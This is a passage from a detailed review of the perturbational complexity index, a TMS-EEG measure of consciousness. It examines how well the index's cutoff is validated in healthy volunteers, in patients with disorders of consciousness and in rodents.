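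The perfect result also seems to depend on how the researchers summarised several recordings from one person. The developers compared the index with PCI-ST on 382 single recordings. The original index had an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, which is the probability that a randomly chosen conscious recording outscores a randomly chosen unconscious one. This means that the scores of single conscious and unconscious recordings overlap slightly. The benchmark figure of 100% therefore probably rests on one score per person, most likely the highest, which is the score the team uses for patients.

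Taking the highest score makes sense if a poorly placed pulse can hide complexity but can't create it. However, every extra recording gives an unconscious person another chance to exceed the cutoff by accident. If that chance were 2% for each recording, it would rise to almost 8% with four independent recordings. A cutoff set on people with one or two recordings each would then be too low for people with four.

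### How much room for error

The cutoff is at the top of the unconscious range, with no margin above it. In the 2013 data, two of the three anaesthetics produced scores of exactly 0.31, and a slightly higher score would have put either of those volunteers in the conscious group. But a low cutoff makes it less likely that a conscious person will be missed. If the researchers had set it halfway between the highest unconscious score and the lowest waking score of 2013, at about 0.375, the volunteer who dreamed under ketamine and scored 0.35 would have counted as unconscious.

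The spread of the scores suggests that false positives are a greater risk than false negatives. Waking scores averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the cutoff of 0.31 is almost five standard deviations below the average, and healthy awake people should hardly ever fall below it. Under midazolam, scores averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the cutoff is only one standard deviation above the average. If scores in a larger group followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, about 16% would exceed the cutoff. The corresponding figures are about 9% for xenon and about 2% for propofol. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on six people per drug.

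A calculation that makes no assumption about the shape of the curve leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the true chance that an unconscious person scores above the cutoff is e. The chance that 24 people in a row all score at or below it is then

(1 − e)²⁴

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives e = 0.117. If almost 12% of unconscious people would score too high, a study of 24 would still find no errors about one time in 20. The 2013 data therefore rule out only error rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence.

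The same worst-case limit holds even though the researchers took the cutoff from the highest score in the group. A simpler argument gives the typical error rate. If a 25th person comes from the same population as the first 24, each of the 25 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new person therefore has a 1 in 25 chance, or 4%, of scoring higher than all the others and being wrongly classed as conscious.

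The developers later listed 37 healthy people recorded while unconscious, 19 of them asleep and 18 under the three anaesthetics. If there were no errors among the 37, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 8%. But all 13 additional people were asleep, so there were still only six people for each drug.

These limits do not account for changes in population, equipment or analysis. They are also valid only if the researchers put everyone in the correct group.

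### Missing and ambiguous reports

People in the unconscious group said afterwards that they had experienced nothing, or could recall nothing. Those who could recall nothing may still have experienced something, since people forget dreams.

Sleep researchers therefore use finer categories for the answers. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, woke seven people every 15 to 30 minutes over a total of 44 nights. The sleepers could describe an experience, report none, or say "I was experiencing something but do not remember what". In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, researchers applied magnetic pulses to six people during non-REM sleep, woke them up to 16 times a night and sorted their answers into the same three categories. They also asked anyone who reported no experience, or one they could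 not remember, how sure they were.

A benchmark restricted to people who can confirm whether they were conscious excludes those who are unsure. This is reasonable when setting a cutoff, since errors in the labels would distort it. But tests generally look more accurate on clear cases than on borderline ones, and the 100% figure doesn't measure how the index performs when a person is unsure. The 2015 experiment included one unsure volunteer, who had been given xenon and had the impression of feeling something just before waking up but could not recall what. Sarasso and colleagues counted this person among the 12 without a conscious experience or any recall of one. No xenon score was higher than 0.24, so if the volunteer was conscious during the recording, the index failed to detect it. However, the feeling may have come after the recording ended.

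Sleep causes a larger problem, because people woken from non-REM sleep often report experiences. According to the figures in *Evoked Alpha Power*, they do so after 42% of awakenings from stage N2, the ordinary lighter form of non-REM sleep, and after 23% of awakenings from N3, the deepest stage.

In their 2013 study, Casali and colleagues recorded six sleepers in deep sleep and classed them as unconscious based on their sleep stage. If each had a 23% chance of having an experience, the chance that none of the six did is only about 21%. The true chance may well be higher, since experience tends to fade most in deep sleep early in the night. Still, one or more of the sleepers could have been dreaming with a score of 0.28 or less, and Casali and colleagues would have counted that score as correct.

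Propofol does not rule out experience either. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, researchers repeatedly sedated and woke 20 volunteers, who reported experiences after some of the awakenings. This sedation may be lighter than the anaesthesia in the benchmark, but the study shows why researchers need to ask people about their experience rather than infer it from the drug they received. The study also met a practical limit, because on the day of the experiment three of the 20 healthy volunteers did not respond clearly enough to the magnetic pulse to be worth recording.

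People who report no experience during sleep may still have been conscious. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* reports that people felt they had slept more deeply when they remembered an experience than when they reported none, the opposite of what we would expect if dreamless sleep were the deepest. One explanation the researchers considered is that some people who reported no experience were conscious but had nothing definite to describe. They might have had only a bare sense of being present or of time passing, which they would not mention when asked the usual question, "What was going through your mind?"

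A sleeper's report can also describe a different period from the one that produced most of her score. Casali and colleagues gave their sleepers about 250 pulses in a session, which takes around nine minutes, and calculated the index from the average response. Researchers normally ask a person woken at the end about the last experience before the alarm. She could have dreamed for the first six minutes and then stopped, or started dreaming seconds before waking.

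Sarasso and colleagues defend their reliance on the volunteers' reports. They consider it unlikely that all 12 volunteers in the propofol and xenon groups dreamed and then forgot, because the volunteers were healthy, had no memory problems, received only one drug each and answered questions within minutes of recovering. They also point out that no behavioural method other than a later report can reveal an experience that a person had while unresponsive.

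The first reply is weaker for propofol than for xenon because propofol can prevent people from forming new memories. Someone whose memory worked well before the injection may therefore not form memories during anaesthesia. Midazolam has the same effect, and doctors often give it partly for that reason.

The scores are a better argument against widespread forgetting. If the index tracks experience and many people in the unconscious group had dreamed and then forgotten, some of them should have scored high despite having nothing to report. None did, so either forgetting was rare or forgotten experiences also go with low scores.

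It is hard to exclude the possibility that people had experiences but formed no memory of them. When neurons respond to a pulse by falling silent together, the response becomes simple, and the same silence might prevent the brain from storing a memory. Low scores and missing reports would then occur together in sleep and under all three anaesthetics, whether or not the person had experienced anything. Researchers cannot use delayed reports to distinguish this failure of memory from a real loss of consciousness, because the person would have nothing to report in either case.

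With ketamine, the doubt is instead whether the reported dreams took place during the recording. Four of the six volunteers had hallucinations or distorted perceptions as they came round, and they might have made up their dreams then. Sarasso and colleagues reply that the dreams had a clear narrative, seemed to last a long time, and were unchanged when the volunteers were asked again an hour later. The four could also distinguish a long phase with no connection to the laboratory from a short one at the end, in which they saw the real room in a distorted form. This makes it much more likely that the dreams took place during the recording, although it can't show exactly when.

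### Scores well above the cutoff

The cutoff gives a yes-or-no answer, but some results suggest that higher scores mean more consciousness. In the 2013 study, six volunteers received a light dose of propofol before the full one. After the light dose, they responded only when someone called their name loudly or repeatedly, or prodded them gently. Their scores of 0.34 to 0.42 were between their waking scores and those under full anaesthesia. The volunteer who was just falling asleep scored 0.39. Casali and colleagues concluded that the index is sensitive to graded changes in the level of consciousness.

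Alternatively, a drowsy person may drift in and out of consciousness over the several minutes of a session. Averaging complex responses with simple ones could then produce an intermediate score even if the person was never in an intermediate state.

Researchers can use psychedelic drugs to test the upper end of the scale, because the drugs produce unusually intense experiences in people who are already awake. If the index measured how rich an experience is, these drugs should raise it above its normal waking level.

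In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023) gave 22 people psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, and a placebo on separate days, two weeks apart. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which capsule was which. On each day, the participants received 200 TMS pulses to each of the premotor, motor and somatosensory cortices and later filled in a questionnaire about what they had felt.

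Psilocybin raised ratings on ten of the questionnaire's 11 scales, including those for complex imagery, bliss and a sense of unity, but not on the scale for anxiety. The index did not change significantly at any of the three sites, although its average was slightly higher on psilocybin. PCI-ST didn't change significantly either. The brain's response to the pulses did change in other ways. After stimulation of the motor cortex, for example, psilocybin strengthened the part of the response between 10 and 25 cycles per second.

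By contrast, the complexity of the ordinary EEG, recorded without pulses, was higher on psilocybin than on the placebo when the participants had their eyes closed. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* had already reported that ketamine, at doses too low to cause anaesthesia, made the spontaneous signal more varied but left the index at its normal waking level.

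Ort and colleagues conclude that psilocybin makes the brain's ongoing activity more chaotic without making the interactions between its regions more complex. With 22 participants, the study could have missed a small rise in the index. But the participants' experiences changed dramatically, and changes in their index scores were at most weakly correlated with their ratings of how strong those experiences were, with no correlation reaching 0.5. So among people who are awake, a score of 0.60 is not evidence of a richer experience than a score of 0.50.

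## Clinical studies of patients who cannot report

Almost all minimally conscious patients score above the cutoff, and most vegetative patients score below it. Researchers could not check these scores against patients' reports, so they used the bedside diagnosis instead. They counted minimally conscious patients as conscious because each had shown some behaviour beyond reflexes. From these diagnoses, researchers can estimate how often the index misses a conscious patient, but not how often it gives an unconscious patient a high score, because a vegetative patient may be conscious without showing such behaviour.

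### The first 20 patients

Casali and colleagues (2013) studied 20 patients who had survived a coma. They recorded 48 sessions, aiming the pulses at the frontal and parietal cortex.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Sessions | Range of scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 6 | 15 | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 15 | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 14 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.43 |
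| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 4 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.57 |

The highest vegetative score was 0.31, the same as the highest score among unconscious healthy volunteers. The lowest minimally conscious score was 0.32. This gap of 0.01 amounts to only about 80 patterns out of roughly 2,500 in a response matrix with a tenth of its cells active. The two groups would have overlapped if the highest-scoring vegetative patient had scored 0.02 higher or the lowest-scoring minimally conscious patient 0.02 lower.

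The two locked-in patients are closest to the benchmark because they could communicate. They scored as high as healthy people, so near-total paralysis does not by itself lower the index.

Twelve of the 20 patients came from the 2012 bedside study described earlier, in which vegetative patients had shown simple responses and the others complex ones. For those 12, the index quantified a difference the researchers had already seen. The researchers also knew each patient's diagnosis. Casali and colleagues asked for a larger, independent sample, and for tests on vegetative patients whose brain activity shows that they are following instructions.

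### Applying the cutoff to larger groups

In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues studied a larger sample of 81 patients who could not communicate, applying a cutoff they had already set on the benchmark population. They stimulated about 71% of the patients at three or more sites and used each patient's highest score.

Of the 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored above 0.31. Because the group was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 82% to 99%. Articles published as late as 2026 still give a detection rate of about 95% based on these patients. That rate describes patients who had shown some sign of awareness at the bedside. Conscious patients who show no sign may have more severe injuries, and the index may miss them more often.

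The 43 vegetative patients fell into three subgroups:

- 13 (30%) had no significant response to the pulse at any site.
- 21 (49%) responded, but scored 0.31 or less.
- 9 (21%) scored above 0.31.

Sinitsyn and colleagues then repeated the test on 24 patients at the Research Center of Neurology in Moscow, using the same equipment, analysis and cutoff. Eleven of their 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31, as did one patient who had emerged from that state. Across this study and the 2016 one, 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients (94%) scored above the cutoff.

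The one minimally conscious patient below the cutoff scored 0.27. The researchers stimulated only one site in that patient, so a pulse elsewhere might have produced a higher score. They had planned to test several sites in every patient, but brain damage and growing tiredness limited them to one site in 12 patients and two in another 10.

The Moscow study improved on the 2013 design because the people who calculated the scores did not know the diagnoses. But it was not fully independent of the original team. Two of its authors, Silvia Casarotto and Angela Comanducci, worked in Milan and had led the 2016 study. Casarotto was one of the two people who analysed the responses to the pulses, and Comanducci classified the ordinary EEG recordings. The study shows that another hospital can collect usable recordings and get similar results, but not that another laboratory can do the whole procedure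 alone.

### Complex responses despite an abnormal resting EEG

An ordinary EEG, recorded without pulses, is much cheaper and easier to obtain. A nearly normal EEG is good evidence of consciousness, even in an unresponsive patient. Abnormal EEGs are harder to interpret, because some patients who are plainly aware have EEGs dominated by the slow waves typical of deep sleep.

*Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) compared resting EEG with the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 39 minimally conscious patients. The EEG was mildly abnormal in ten patients, moderately abnormal in 22 and severely abnormal in seven. All of the severe group and about half of the moderate group had more slow activity and less of the normal resting rhythm than any healthy volunteer. Yet all 39 patients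 had a PCI above 0.31, and PCI did not differ significantly between the three EEG groups.

The researchers suggest that damaged areas produce large slow waves that dominate the scalp recording, while the rest of the cortex keeps working. Averaging the responses removes most of these waves, which reveals the complexity of the remaining network.

This result does not add 39 new cases to the 50 above, because 28 of the 40 patients the team recruited had already been in the 2016 study. The group also can't include either of the two minimally conscious patients who scored low in 2016, unless the new analysis raised their scores. The 100% detection rate is therefore less impressive than it looks. The recording procedure also helped, because the team avoided damaged cortex and adjusted the coil at the start of each session until the pulse produced a clear early response. A hospital that took less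 care would probably miss more patients.

Among these patients, the index did not correlate with the total score on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which measures behavioral responsiveness. It was barely better than chance at separating patients who showed more evidence of following commands from those who showed less. The Moscow results were similar. The highest index value there, 0.61, came from a patient with a severely abnormal EEG and no sign of following commands.

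Casali and colleagues had described their minimally conscious patients as having an intermediate level of consciousness, matching their intermediate scores. The scores did not correlate with behaviour, which makes this interpretation doubtful. Injury could lower the score without making a person less conscious. For example, the six patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state could communicate, but their scores averaged only 0.43, compared with 0.55 in healthy people.

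*Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2026) used the PCI-ST variant on people with early Alzheimer's disease. Their scores were significantly reduced, according to a news report by DiGravio. People at this stage have trouble with memory and attention, but nobody doubts that they are conscious.

### Why most vegetative patients score low

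Many vegetative patients have large areas of cortex that are structurally intact, active and able to react to a pulse. Something must prevent the reaction from becoming complex, and the sleep experiments suggested that neurons falling silent together might be the cause.

Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, looked for the same silent periods in 16 vegetative patients who were awake with their eyes open. All 16 came from the low-scoring subgroup of the 2016 study. For comparison, the researchers recorded 20 healthy volunteers awake and eight of them again in deep sleep.

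Scalp electrodes cannot detect whether individual neurons have stopped firing, so the researchers relied on a large slow wave and a drop in activity faster than 20 cycles per second, which accompany silent periods in recordings from inside the brain. All 16 patients showed both signs at every site tested, whether or not slow waves were already present before the pulse. The healthy sleepers also showed them, but no healthy person who was awake did.

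The next analysis tested whether the silence cut short the effects of the pulse. While a pulse is still influencing the cortex, the electrical waves at a given electrode rise and fall at the same moments after every pulse. Once the influence ends, their timing varies randomly from pulse to pulse. The table gives the average times when this happened, in milliseconds after the pulse.

| Event | Healthy, awake | Healthy, deep sleep | Vegetative, low score |
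|---|---|---|---|
| Fast activity begins to drop | no drop | 127 | 103 |
| Waves lose their consistent timing (parietal pulses) | 248 | 168 | 167 |
| Complexity stops growing | 272 | not given | 197 |

Patients whose neurons fell silent earliest also tended to lose consistent timing earliest, and their complexity stopped growing sooner. The timing of the silence accounted for 46% of the variation in when complexity stopped growing.

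In the sequence Rosanova and colleagues propose, the pulse first makes neurons near the coil fire. Their activity opens potassium channels or triggers strong inhibition, which silences them for up to a few hundred milliseconds. While silent, they cannot pass on or return signals. When they start firing again, their timing is unrelated to the pulse, so later activity is not a consistent effect of it. Areas that would otherwise have exchanged signals for another tenth of a second each respond once and stop.

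Brain injury could cause this by cutting the fibres through which the brainstem keeps the cortex active, or by destroying so many connections between cortical areas that the surviving neurons receive too little excitation. In both cases, undamaged cortex would behave as if asleep. This offers some hope for treatment, because a change in how neurons behave may be reversible even when the damage that caused it is not.

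One patient's recovery fits this account. The team first recorded the patient 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation, when the diagnosis was vegetative state. Over the next two weeks, the patient became minimally conscious and then emerged from that state. The silent periods weakened from one recording to the next, the effects of the pulse lasted longer, and the index rose to levels found in conscious people.

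The study explains low scores better than it explains unconsciousness. The researchers chose the 16 patients for their low scores and did not include minimally conscious patients or high-scoring vegetative ones for comparison, so the results cannot show how well silent periods distinguish conscious patients from unconscious ones. The correlations also leave open whether the silence caused the loss of complexity or the injury caused both.

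Recordings from awake healthy volunteers in this study scored between 0.32 and 0.64, a wider range than the 0.44 to 0.67 in the original 2013 data. A single recording from a healthy, awake person can therefore come within 0.01 of the cutoff, which is another reason to stimulate more than one site before concluding that a patient's score is low.

Thirteen patients had no response at all, which silent periods do not explain. Researchers record their score as 0, although the formula gives no value for an empty matrix. Most of these patients had brain damage from lack of oxygen, which can destroy cortex throughout the brain. The extent of the damage makes consciousness unlikely in many of them, but the score of 0 does not measure how their remaining cortex interacts.

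### High scores in vegetative patients

Nine vegetative patients in the 2016 study and four of the 11 in Moscow scored above the cutoff. Casarotto and colleagues concluded that such patients may have a capacity for consciousness that they cannot express in behaviour. Some of them may instead have been unconscious, even though their cortex gave a complex response. The score cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which call for very different treatment of the patient and the family.

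Ordinary measurement error is a poor explanation for the Moscow cases. The seven low-scoring vegetative patients there scored 0.20 to 0.26, and the four high-scoring ones scored 0.45 to 0.56. Any cutoff from 0.27 to 0.44 would have divided these 11 patients the same way. Repeated testing doesn't explain the high scores either, because the researchers had stimulated two of the four at only one site. The high-scoring patients' brains almost certainly did respond in a complex way, but it is unclear whether complexity indicates consciousness in a severely injured brain.

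The benchmark gives no direct estimate of how often an unconscious person with an injured brain would score high, because it included no such people. The 48 participants with brain injuries were all awake and conscious. Casarotto and colleagues (2024) describe the unconscious group as consisting entirely of healthy people who were asleep or anaesthetised. The benchmark does show that a conscious person with an injured brain can score high.

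Sinitsyn and colleagues argue that it is "parsimonious to assume" a hidden capacity for consciousness in these patients, since high scores have always accompanied consciousness elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument for treating them as possibly conscious, but the evidence comes from healthy people and patients who could communicate. A severe injury might spare an area of cortex that responds in a complex way while destroying something else that consciousness requires, and studies of sleep and anaesthesia would not reveal this.

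#### A worked example

How far to trust a high score depends on how many vegetative patients are conscious. Suppose that 20% are, which is close to the proportion of unresponsive patients who carried out mental tasks in the study by Bodien and colleagues. Suppose also that the index detects 95% of conscious patients, as it does in the minimally conscious state, and gives a false positive in 4% of unconscious ones, the rate expected from the 24 healthy people studied in 2013.

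The index would then give high scores to 19 of the 20 conscious patients and about three of the 80 unconscious ones, so about 86% of the patients with high scores would be conscious. The next table shows the results if fewer patients are conscious, or if the false-positive rate is 12%, roughly the highest rate consistent with the 2013 data.

| Conscious patients per 100 | False-positive rate | Conscious with high score | Unconscious with high score | Share of high scorers who are conscious |
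|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 19 | 3.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 12% | 19 | 9.6 | 66% |
| 5 | 4% | 4.75 | 3.8 | 56% |
| 5 | 12% | 4.75 | 11.4 | 29% |

The first row predicts high scores in about 22% of vegetative patients, very close to the 21% that Casarotto and colleagues observed. But the same result would occur if none of the patients were conscious and the false-positive rate were 21%. That rate is very unlikely for healthy brains, since it would give only about a 0.4% chance of finding no errors among 24 healthy volunteers, but there is no such evidence for injured brains.

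#### Evidence from recovery

Of the eight high-scoring patients in the 2016 study whose outcome is known, six later became minimally conscious. Recovery was less likely in the other two subgroups. In the Moscow study, the outcome is known for three of the four high-scoring vegetative patients, and only one improved. With so few patients, the difference between the studies is not statistically significant. Across both studies, seven of the 11 high-scoring patients with known outcomes improved.

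This is useful for prognosis, but it does not establish that the patients were conscious during the test. A cortex that can already support complex responses may be more likely to recover later, even if the person was unconscious at the time.

A failure to recover is equally hard to interpret. One of the two Moscow patients who remained vegetative had a score of 0.56, the second highest of all 24 patients and higher than that of the patient who could communicate. The score may have been a false positive, or the patient may have been conscious but permanently unable to respond because of their injuries. Sinitsyn and colleagues say their sample was too small and their outcome data too incomplete to test whether the index predicts recovery.

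Patients who recover could in principle give delayed reports, like those used in studies of dreaming and ketamine. Remembering events from the day of the test would be strong evidence that a high score was correct. But severe brain injury often damages memory, so a lack of memories would not be evidence against the score.

#### Evidence from brain metabolism

Positron emission tomography (PET) can show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. The brains of minimally conscious patients generally use more than those of vegetative patients. *Measures of metabolism and complexity in the brain* compares PET with the index in 24 patients, nine of them vegetative. The two methods agreed in 22. Four patients who were unresponsive at the bedside had both preserved metabolism and a high index.

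PET uses a radioactive tracer rather than a magnetic pulse, so neither the click of the coil nor a muscle twitch under it could have produced the agreement between PET and the index. The agreement also makes an accidental high score less likely. But both methods depend on how well the cortex is working. If a cortex could work fairly well without supporting consciousness, both would misclassify the same patient. Researchers also check PET against bedside behaviour, so it has no better standard for unresponsive patients than the index has.

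The terms researchers use can imply that unresponsive patients are conscious when this is not settled. Chatelle, Aubinet and colleagues, who studied PET scans from 48 vegetative and 87 minimally conscious patients, use "non-behavioural MCS" for unresponsive patients whose brain activity resembles that of the minimally conscious state (MCS). That resemblance does not establish that the patients are conscious.

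#### Evidence from covert command-following

The best available evidence would come from vegetative patients who can follow instructions mentally. If a patient reliably passes the mental tasks described earlier, it is hard to deny that they are conscious and understand the request, so a high index in that patient would almost certainly be correct. Testing many such patients would show how sensitive the index is in people who are conscious but show no outward sign of it, the group for whom doctors most need it. Casali and colleagues asked for this test in 2013.

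A patient who failed the tasks could still be conscious, since the tasks also miss most patients who can visibly follow commands. The tasks can therefore confirm some high scores but cannot identify the false ones. No existing test can establish that an injured person is unconscious, so the false-positive rate among vegetative patients remains unknown.

### Use in hospitals

In 2018, the American Academy of Neurology found that the index may help distinguish the minimally conscious state from the vegetative state, but that no diagnostic procedure for these patients had moderate or strong supporting evidence. In 2020, the European Academy of Neurology included TMS-EEG among the methods it suggested for assessing patients. In an international survey, fewer than 10% of clinicians who treat these patients had access to advanced tests of this kind.

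The procedure is long and requires specially trained staff. In Moscow, each examination took two and a half to three hours, including fitting the electrodes and recording the resting EEG. Staff must keep the patient awake throughout, because sleep alone could produce a low score. Some patients cannot safely receive magnetic pulses.

The index is harder to use in intensive care. Families and doctors often decide within days of an injury whether to continue life support, but most of the evidence for the index comes from patients tested weeks or months later. Many patients can go without sedatives for only a few minutes, which is too short for a recording at even one site. Since propofol and midazolam lower the index in healthy people, a low score in a sedated patient may reflect the drug rather than the injury.

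*Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of the index on one critically ill patient. A range of other assessments had suggested a vegetative state, but the response to the pulses suggested that the patient might be conscious. The case shows that the test is feasible at this stage, but not that the index was right and the other assessments wrong, because the patient could not give a report that would settle the disagreement. Matteo Fecchio had also worked on the 2016, 2018 and 2024 studies, so this is again not an independent test.

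Researchers elsewhere have begun to use PCI-ST to track the effects of treatment. *Perturbational complexity index in assessing responsiveness to rTMS treatment* describes a trial in which 20 minimally conscious patients received real and sham courses of repeated magnetic stimulation in random order. This avoids some of the difficulties of diagnosis, because researchers can compare each patient's scores with that patient's earlier ones without having to classify the patient by a cutoff. If the score rose, doctors would still need to see a matching change in behaviour before they could say that the patient had benefited.

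A larger trial is under way at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to Decentrialz's *Using Brain Measurements to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, a listing of the study, researchers plan to test 120 adults in intensive care at two sites to find out whether TMS-EEG predicts their condition six months later. Decisions about life support could distort the result, because most deaths after severe brain injury follow its withdrawal. If doctors knew the scores and withdrew treatment sooner from patients with low ones, those who died would have had no chance to recover, and low scores would appear to predict death even if they had no medical significance.

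## Experiments on rats, mice and other animals

Rats and mice, like people, show more complex brain responses to a pulse when they are awake than when they are under anaesthesia. The two main rodent studies measured this with the PCI-ST variant, and neither applied a cutoff from human data. Animals can't report afterwards whether they were dreaming, so the researchers judged unconsciousness by whether the animal reacted to pain or other unpleasant stimuli.

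In *Consciousness and complexity*, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) accept either reports or minimal but reliable behavioural signs as evidence of consciousness in people. Animals can't give reports, only behavioural signs, so a rat that lay still while dreaming would count as unconscious.

In animals, researchers can place electrodes inside the brain and find out which neurons produce a complex response. They can rarely do this in people.

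### Rats under three anaesthetics

*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) reported the first direct test of the method in living animals. The team included Casali, who was first author on the 2013 paper. They implanted two fine wires in the motor cortex of each of 12 rats and passed a current of 50 microamperes between the wires for one millisecond every ten seconds. Sixteen steel screws, set through the skull to touch the membrane around the brain, recorded the responses. The researchers usually averaged 90 responses.

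Stimulating the cortex through implanted wires avoids the click and tap of a magnetic coil, but it could still have made muscles twitch and send signals back to the cortex. The researchers filmed the whiskers of four rats with a high-speed camera and found no movement after single pulses.

The team recorded each rat awake, with its head and body restrained, and again under an anaesthetic on the same day. They raised the dose until the rat no longer reacted to having its tail pinched with forceps. In pilot experiments, rats on lower doses had already lost the righting reflex, which turns a rat upright when it is laid on its back, but they still reacted to pain. These two common tests of unconsciousness in rodents therefore give different results at the same dose.

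| Anaesthetic | Rats | PCI-ST awake | PCI-ST anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 9 | 42.4 | 6.6 |
| Sevoflurane | 10 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Ketamine | 8 | 41.8 | 21.1 |

These averages cover the period from 80 to 600 milliseconds after the pulse. Before 80 milliseconds, the waking and anaesthetised responses were about equally complex.

Propofol reduced the number of separate components in the response from 4.4 to 1.6 and the average number of state transitions in each from 9.4 to 4.1. The response therefore became more uniform across the cortex and changed less over time.

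Under propofol and sevoflurane, fast electrical activity dropped sharply about 80 milliseconds after the pulse. The response then lost its consistent timing at about 130 milliseconds, compared with about 300 in awake rats. Rosanova and colleagues found the same sequence in vegetative patients. It suggests that the neurons had fallen silent together, though screws on the surface of the brain cannot confirm this. Arena and colleagues also tried stronger pulses under propofol, up to 100 microamperes. The drop in fast activity became deeper and longer, and complexity stayed below the waking level in every rat, so a weak pulse cannot explain the low scores.

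The results for ketamine were less clear. In the human experiment described earlier, it barely lowered the index, and all six volunteers reported dreams. In the rats it halved the score, although the score remained well above those for propofol and sevoflurane. The number of transitions fell significantly, but the number of components did not.

The rats may have been dreaming, but with a less complex cortical response than the human volunteers had. They may also have drifted in and out of consciousness, or been unconscious throughout. Unlike the human volunteers, they could not tell the researchers what they had experienced.

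Some researchers also use the term *capacity for consciousness* for what the score measures in rats. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity* (2022) reanalyses recordings from rats at two levels of ketamine anaesthesia. At the lighter level, the rats were unresponsive, but their PCI-ST was not significantly lower than when they were awake. The researchers saw this as consistent with the human result, but noted that the scores still tended to be lower and that their sample was smaller than the earlier one. With a small sample, a real decrease can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Because the study used PCI-ST as its measure of the capacity for consciousness, it could not also test whether PCI-ST measures that capacity correctly.

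### Mice with electrodes among the neurons

In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (2023), Claar, Rembado and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce the EEG response to electrical stimulation. They held each mouse's head still but let the animal rest or run on a wheel. A pair of wires delivered brief currents of 10 to 100 microamperes to the motor cortex or to the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Thirty electrodes on the skull recorded the EEG. In most of the mice, up to three thin silicon probes, each with 384 recording sites, also recorded the firing of hundreds of individual neurons.

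The researchers delivered up to 120 pulses at a given strength while each mouse was awake and repeated them under isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. They checked that the anaesthetised mouse did not react to a pinch or to an alcohol pad near its nose. PCI-ST averaged 45.5 awake and 16.5 under isoflurane, and it fell in every mouse.

The score also varied a great deal among awake mice:

- Pulses in the deep layers of the cortex gave an average of 52.7, and pulses near the surface gave 35.6.
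- In eight mice with enough recordings of both kinds, the average was 55.2 when they sat still and 39.9 when they ran.

A mouse scored 28% lower when running than at rest. Running does not suggest reduced consciousness, so this is further evidence against using the score to measure how conscious an animal is.

The probes showed where the difference came from. After a pulse in the deep layers, nearby cortical neurons fired within 25 milliseconds, fell silent for about 125 milliseconds and then fired again. Neurons in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, followed the same pattern. In the first wave, cortical neurons fired at about 4 milliseconds and thalamic neurons at about 11. In the second wave, thalamic neurons fired first, at about 148 milliseconds, and cortical neurons followed at about 184.

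Claar and colleagues infer that the signal travels from the cortex to the thalamus and back, and that the thalamus restarts the cortical response with rapid bursts of firing. In all 13 mice tested, the late part of the EEG response was larger on trials when more thalamic neurons fired in bursts. Bursts were much rarer when the mice ran and almost absent under isoflurane. The evidence is limited to timing and correlation, since the team did not switch off the thalamus to see whether the late response disappeared.

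Awake mice had a long silent period near the wires but still scored high, because activity tied to the pulse resumed afterwards. Some rats on ketamine showed a similar pattern. A silent period therefore lowers complexity only if activity tied to the pulse does not resume.

The index is meant to reflect how areas of the cortex affect one another, but it may not do so in mice. In the mouse experiments, an average of only 0.5% of neurons in other cortical areas responded during the first 25 milliseconds after stimulation, compared with 17.8% in the stimulated area. Most of the distant effects came later, probably by way of the thalamus.

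Claar and colleagues summarise two further rodent studies. In one, complexity in anaesthetised mice fell steadily as the isoflurane concentration rose from 0.1% to 1.16%. The other used freely moving rats and mice and found lower complexity in non-REM sleep as well as under anaesthesia. The sleeping animals had been given no drug, so the fall in complexity cannot be merely a chemical side effect of anaesthetics.

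### A contrast without a cutoff

Awake people, rats and mice all have average scores in the 30s or 40s, but this similarity is largely a coincidence of the methods used. Arena and colleagues, however, write that using the same settings as in human studies allows "direct interspecies comparison".

| | People | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Magnetic field through the skull | Current in the motor cortex | Current in the motor or somatosensory cortex |
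| Recording | 60 electrodes on the scalp | 16 screws touching the brain's outer membrane | 30 electrodes on the skull |
| Evidence of unconsciousness | Mostly reports after waking | No reaction to a tail pinch | No reaction to a pinch or alcohol |
| PCI-ST awake | 48 | 32.5 to 42.4 | 45.5 |
| PCI-ST unconscious | 14 | 6.6 to 21.1 | 16.5 |

Each difference in method can change the score. Using fewer electrodes lowers waking scores, as described earlier. A longer recording can contain more transitions, and the mouse scores cover almost 800 milliseconds, compared with 520 for the rat scores.

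The depth of the wires, which has no equivalent in magnetic stimulation, matters even more. Among six awake rats, PCI-ST rose by about 45 points per millimetre of depth. At that rate, placing the wires half a millimetre deeper would add about 23 points, slightly more than the difference between waking and ketamine anaesthesia.

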